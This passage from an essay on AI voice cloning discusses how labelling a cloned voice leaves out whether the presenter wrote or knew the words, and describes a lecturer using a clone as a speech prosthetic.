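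Wu advises teachers to use only portraits and voices they have permission to use, and to say that AI made the clip. Couleur 3's reminders did something similar for radio, and European rules already require broadcasters to label such clones. The audience learns from a label that the voice is artificial, but not whether the presenter wrote, read or even knew about the words, which is what the parents most need to know. A presenter could tell them more with a line such as "I wrote this message and a clone is reading it".

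One participant in the Australian survey wrote that "if something is worth expressing, a human should express it", with an exception only for a voice that is "a prosthetic for someone who can't speak". For example, a lecturer who has lost her voice to illness could type her answers and have a cloned voice speak them while she sits in front of the class. The voice would be as synthetic as any in the radio test, but she would still be thinking, paying attention and replying to the class herself.
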